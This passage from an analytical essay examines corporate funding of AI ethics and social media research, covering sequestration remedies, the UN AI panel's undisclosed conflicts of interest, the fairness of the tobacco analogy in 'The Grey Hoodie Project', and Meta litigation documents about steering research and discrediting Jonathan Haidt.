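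The strongest remedy is sequestration, ending or sharply limiting financial ties between companies and the researchers who study their products. The Abdallas take the idea from Daniel Goldberg, who argued in *Public Health Ethics* in 2019 that it should come before disclosure. Sequestration would prevent industrial selection. If the company in the example had never been allowed to pay the experimenters, the share of papers reporting harm would have stayed at 45%.

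However, stopping the payments is different from excluding the people who have received them. Every experimenter in the example has taken company money, so an expert panel that barred recipients would be skewed in the other direction, because it would consist entirely of long-term researchers, whose studies find harm 60% of the time.

### The case for keeping some ties

The Abdallas concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also oppose an absolute firewall, because working with companies gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps turn research into better products and policies.

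Refusing company funding could also leave universities short of money. US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation came to $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of Meta's spending presumably went into building products, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but even 1% of it would exceed the federal total. If universities gave up company money and nobody replaced it, companies' own staff might do more of the research on AI's effects, which would make that research less independent.

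Access to data on a company's terms can also cause problems for research. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing project with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that this was deliberate. In a later collaboration on the 2020 election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Around the election, Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced that content during the study period. The published papers did not mention these measures.

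Legislation is probably the best answer to the access problem. The Abdallas call for laws that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics analyse their systems, and the European Union's Digital Services Act provides a basis for this with online platforms. Researchers with a legal right to the data would not need to stay on good terms with the company, though their work would still need funding.

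### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The United Nations (UN) faced these questions in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence on AI for governments. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest.

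In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interest. The panel's report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. They stressed that this lack of disclosure was not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The AI panel's problem stems partly from its founding resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure.

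On 25 September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported for Byline Times that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The UN's rules assume that some members will have interests to declare, so this acknowledgement is not an admission of bias. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a newsletter essay on experts with several public roles, writes that the UN assessed declarations before nominating members and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. Those safeguards go beyond disclosure, but without published declarations, outsiders cannot tell which ties the UN considered or who has to step aside from what. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, listed the panel's "structural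 opacity" among four objections to its first thematic brief.

The critics have interests of their own, and the July article discloses two of them in notes. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Stricter models were available. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, but allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The European Union's scientific panel on AI excludes anyone who works for, or has a contract with, a provider of AI systems. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Shrishak and Ryan had urged the European Commission to guard that panel against industry influence. They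 argued that the Commission and member states already fund the best academics and could easily fill the panel.

However, a rule about jobs and contracts might not have prevented the UN dispute, because the reported ties were to donors who had financed AI companies. A researcher can take a grant from an investor's foundation without having a contract with the company, but a published declaration of interests could reveal that grant.

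## Whether the comparison with tobacco is fair

The third premise is that the tobacco case is a sound guide to how company money changes research and how to respond. Abdalla and Abdalla call the analogy "both polarizing and imperfect". They use it to show readers what to look for and to turn the "negative gut reaction" most people have to tobacco money against technology money. Even if the comparison is a good guide, it could be an unfair way to provoke that reaction.

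"The Grey Hoodie Project" opens by asking readers to imagine more than 10,000 health policy researchers at the largest conference in their field. One topic is the harm from smoking, and cigarette companies have funded much of the event and many of the speakers. According to the paper, most public health academics would find this inconceivable. Governments wouldn't ask the speakers for advice either, because Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The paper then replaces smoking with AI and cigarette companies with Big Tech, and says that machine learning already works this way.

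This is a reasonable test of consistency. Anyone who objects to the imaginary conference but accepts the real ones needs to name a relevant difference. But the funder's stake in what the speakers say is only one reason to object to the imaginary conference. Cigarettes also kill, and the companies spent decades denying it. The stake alone is enough for a conflict of interest, but the deaths and the denials probably cause most of the disgust, which makes the argument more persuasive but no better supported. An example from a less hated industry would test the reasoning better. If vaccine makers paid for a conference on vaccine safety, many people would want to know who had funded the speakers, even if they thought vaccines had saved millions of lives.

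The brothers defend the comparison on the practical grounds that they found readers engaged more critically with the paper's ideas when it brought up tobacco. This is their impression from workshopping the paper, so it is weak evidence that the comparison improves anyone's judgment. But they have a good reply to readers who trusted peer review, which is that health research had it too. That argument doesn't depend on disgust at tobacco. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, so they can catch a bad statistical test but can't see the studies that nobody funded. In the invented example of the 100 researchers, every paper could deserve to pass peer review while the literature as a whole shifted in the company's favour.

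### How reviewers, scholars and Google reacted

Mohamed Abdalla told the technology news site The Register that the brothers had first submitted the paper to FAccT, where all the reviewers gave it the lowest possible score (*Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*, 2021). At AIES, two of the three reviewers gave it the highest score and the third gave it the next highest. The New Statesman reported that academics at another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". It did not name the conference, which was probably FAccT.

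FAccT is one of the conferences whose sponsors the paper criticises, so its reviewers may have been defensive. They also knew the field well and may have seen real weaknesses, such as the inference from "has ever had a company award" to "looking to Big Tech for money". The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

By April 2021, the only professors who had written to the brothers in support were their supervisors and Max Tegmark of MIT, though some researchers had agreed with them on social media. Mohamed suspected that others were wary of speaking about a sensitive topic, but he also thought that many "fundamentally disagree with the thesis". He told the New Statesman that change was difficult even for researchers who wanted it, because whoever refused company money first would lose it while everyone else kept taking it.

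Frank Pasquale, a law professor and author of *The Black Box Society*, gave the comparison qualified support. He told The Register that people need concrete metaphors for online harms because they are hard to picture. He was most struck by the use of uncertainty. Tobacco companies had asked who could know whether smoking caused cancer, and he thought this had "successfully deflected a lot of lawmaking". He said many academics now talk the same way about possible harms from YouTube and other platforms, and use the uncertainty to justify more funding and study.

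The resemblance is real, but a company and an academic can express the same doubt for different reasons. According to the Abdallas, tobacco companies accepted internally that smoking was linked to cancer while they cast doubt on it in public. An academic who says that the evidence about YouTube is unclear may believe it, and may be right. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which draws on the Abdallas' work, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence but warn that setting the standard of proof too high can delay regulation and protect companies, as it did with tobacco.

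Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft declined to comment to The Register. Google said that it had made more than 6,500 grants to outside researchers in 15 years, and that its open-application programmes gave "unrestricted funding to faculty and graduate students". If recipients can spend the money as they like, Google has little power to dictate a project after making the award, which answers part of the criticism. But Google still chooses the winners, so applicants can tailor their proposals to suit it, and industrial selection can occur.

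### Where tobacco and technology differ

People still object to the comparison. O'Connor, who co-wrote the studies of industry influence on social media research, lists some complaints about those studies in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). Critics, often academics with company funding or collaborators, told her that technology isn't harmful in the way tobacco and oil are. They also said their friends at Meta were good people and good researchers.

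The Abdallas acknowledge that people largely consider Big Tech to have had a net positive effect on society, which almost nobody would say of cigarettes. But a product's benefits don't remove the conflict of interest. Drugs save lives, yet studies paid for by drug makers report higher effectiveness than other studies.

The benefits matter more in choosing a remedy. Health researchers lost little of scientific value when they cut ties with cigarette companies, but AI researchers who did the same could lose access to data and systems they need to study the harms at all. Medicine may be a better model than tobacco control, since universities still work with drug companies but under rules such as public registration of clinical trials. An analogy chosen because it disgusts readers is likely to push them towards the strictest remedy, even where a milder one would do.

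The harms of AI are also harder to establish. The brothers say it is much easier to point to one person's death than to show that Facebook's recommendation algorithms damage democracy. Often the company is only an intermediary. It may, for instance, sell facial recognition to a police force, which then decides whom to stop.

This difficulty could make company money more influential. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026), O'Connor compares designing a study to a maze of forking paths. Researchers choose whom to study, what to ask, how long to follow people and which statistics to run. Someone who wants a particular result can choose the path most likely to produce it, even unconsciously. Most paths lead to an effect that is large and easy to measure, so the choice matters more when the effect is small or slow to appear.

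But the difficulty also weakens the comparison. We now know that smoking causes cancer, so it is easy to see which research helped mislead the public. Most questions in AI ethics have no such settled answer. If a company funds a professor who concludes that a hiring algorithm is fairer than human managers, the fact that tobacco-funded doubts turned out to be wrong doesn't show that the professor is wrong.

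Many researchers with company ties also criticise the companies. Mohamed Abdalla, for example, interned at Google before writing the paper. The brothers don't deny that such critics exist, but think they are probably a minority at the workshops and conferences that Big Tech supports, though they give no count. The content of the criticism also matters. A researcher may criticise a company's face recognition system for making more errors on dark skin and still assume that the answer is a more accurate system, which the company could sell. That would fit the brothers' worry that company money favours technical fixes. But if they treat favourable papers as signs of influence and critical papers as compatible with it, no paper could be evidence against their claim. They would need to say in advance how much criticism they would expect from a field without company money.

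The brothers' position on intent is the least consistent part of the comparison. Tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry deliberately manipulating science, but they use it to explain an influence that they say needs no deliberate manipulation. They named the paper after a covert campaign, and they end their discussion with a call to action adapted from tobacco control, declaring that academic naivety about the companies' "intentions is no longer excusable". They then demand that researchers expose the companies' "manipulation", adding to the original wording "whether intentional or otherwise", though it is hard to see what unintentional manipulation would be. The history of drug or food company funding would have caused less of a gut reaction and suited their stated thesis better, because much of the evidence there concerns incentives and selection.

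### Evidence of intent at Google

Three events in late 2020, soon after the preprint, gave the brothers some evidence of what Google wanted. In October, a leaked document showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" to push back against European Commission plans for more competition in digital advertising, according to the New Statesman. In December, Timnit Gebru, who researched AI ethics at Google, said the company had fired her after she resisted efforts to quash her work on discrimination in AI language technology. Google said she had resigned. The same month, leaked files showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Scientists working on certain sensitive topics, including the effects of AI, also had to consult the policy and public relations teams. Mohamed said that events had turned a "theoretical paper into a practical, applied paper".

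The preprint came before these episodes, so the brothers could not have built their theory to fit them. But two of the three concern Google's control over its own employees. Even if Gebru's account is entirely right, a professor with a Google grant is in a different position, because the university pays the salary and tenure makes dismissal difficult. The episodes still suggest that Google cared what its researchers published about AI's harms. A company that cared so much about its own papers was probably not completely indifferent to the papers it funded elsewhere, but that is an inference, and no leaked grant file supports it.

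Google's plan for "academic allies" is more relevant because it concerns people outside the company and an attempt to influence policy. But the plan was about competition in advertising rather than AI ethics, and an ally may have held the same views before Google took any interest, as Steven Parrish said of the scientists in Project Whitecoat.

### The Meta documents

The Abdallas had no company files from lawsuits, but some of Meta's have since come out in litigation. US school districts are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat over harm to young users, and in November 2025 their lawyers described an internal Meta study called Project Mercury. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of quitting Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's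 *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts allege that Meta then shut the research down.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the filing relied on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions, and that the company had stopped Project Mercury because its method was flawed (Neowin, *Meta allegedly hid research findings related to mental health*). He added that the full record would show that Meta had "researched issues that matter most" and made real changes to protect teenagers (Dawn, *Meta buried evidence of social media harm*, 2025). The objection to the method is plausible, because people know when they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But if the method had been Meta's only concern, it could have run a better study.

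Some Meta employees have made the tobacco comparison themselves. In August 2026, jurors in a separate trial in Tennessee saw messages in which a user experience researcher compared the company's strategy to that of tobacco firms (MLex, 2026). At the same trial, a senior data analyst defended keeping user research private. He said a famous leak had shown him that outsiders could leave such research "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. People inside Meta therefore disagreed, but an employee's use of the analogy doesn't make it accurate.

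More revealing documents became public in the school districts' litigation in October 2026. Meta had copied lawyers into the correspondence and argued that attorney-client privilege protected it, but the judge disagreed, O'Connor writes. Some of the documents concern Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to teenagers' worsening mental health and supports banning it for children under 16. Meta had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

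Auerbach (2026), in *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach*, quotes notes from a meeting at which a research vice-president appears to have asked, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" This is clear evidence of a wish to influence academics, but it also suggests that at least one senior person at Meta thought academics could not be bought, though the title "The Grey Hoodie Project" implies the opposite. Auerbach adds that the people involved worked in research and were not Meta's top executives.

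There is less evidence that anyone acted on these ideas. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* that one executive hoped to get "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write a "take-down piece". Gelman says nobody from Facebook or Meta has ever contacted him about Haidt or his work, and called the revelation "absolutely horrible". Candice Odgers, a professor at UC Irvine who has criticised Haidt's book, objected to an article in the London *Times* that she thought implied Meta had paid her. She says Meta has never approached her to shape what she says in public about adolescents and social media. Heer found nothing in the notes that referred directly to her.

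The documents about research questions are closer to the Abdallas' concerns. O'Connor quotes Meta researchers who complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" their joint study with the University of Chicago on young people's social and emotional trends. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it covered only social support and positive outcomes. They also understood that the lawyers would not approve "a longitudinal study of any kind", meaning one that follows the same people over time. If they were right, Meta's lawyers were ruling out long-term studies directly, whereas the company in the invented example only paid for more short experiments.

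Other documents describe Meta's plan to work on young people's mental health with the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Meta wanted to "get credit" for proposing an assessment and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". It considered working with another group if it could not influence the academies enough, and ensuring "product feature evaluations are excluded". This resembles the tobacco industry's practice of funding research on anything except the effects of smoking. The lawyers' role also resembles the one lawyers played at the Council for Tobacco Research.

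O'Connor is a critic of Meta and has chosen the most damaging passages. The plaintiffs want thousands more documents released, and these could make Meta's conduct look better or worse. Even so, the quoted passages leave little doubt that some people at Meta wanted to influence which questions scientists asked.

These documents concern one company, Meta, and social media. They don't cover grants to people who study AI ethics or any of the other 13 companies on the Abdallas' list. They do support using the history of tobacco as a guide to what to look for. That history suggests checking whether lawyers have a say in study design and whether a company wants credit for research that avoids its own product, and both proved worth checking at Meta.

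They also show how relying on a gut reaction can do harm. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), danah boyd, who studies teenagers' use of technology, writes that she and many other scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of Meta's plans. She has worked for technology companies, though never for Meta, which she calls "unethical to the core". Colleagues and news outlets have told her that her past taints her, so she has stayed out of several recent debates. Heer argues that Haidt's research may be weaker than Haidt believes, but that Meta's scheme has made this possibility harder to discuss.

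Years earlier, boyd had overseen research for a task force on internet safety, and its findings had displeased a politician. A journalist from the television programme *Frontline* then questioned her for weeks, and boyd answered each question with more studies. In their last call, the journalist apologised and said she had been assigned to show that boyd was falsifying data for the technology industry. The journalist had concluded that boyd was only reporting the research findings, and she dropped the story.
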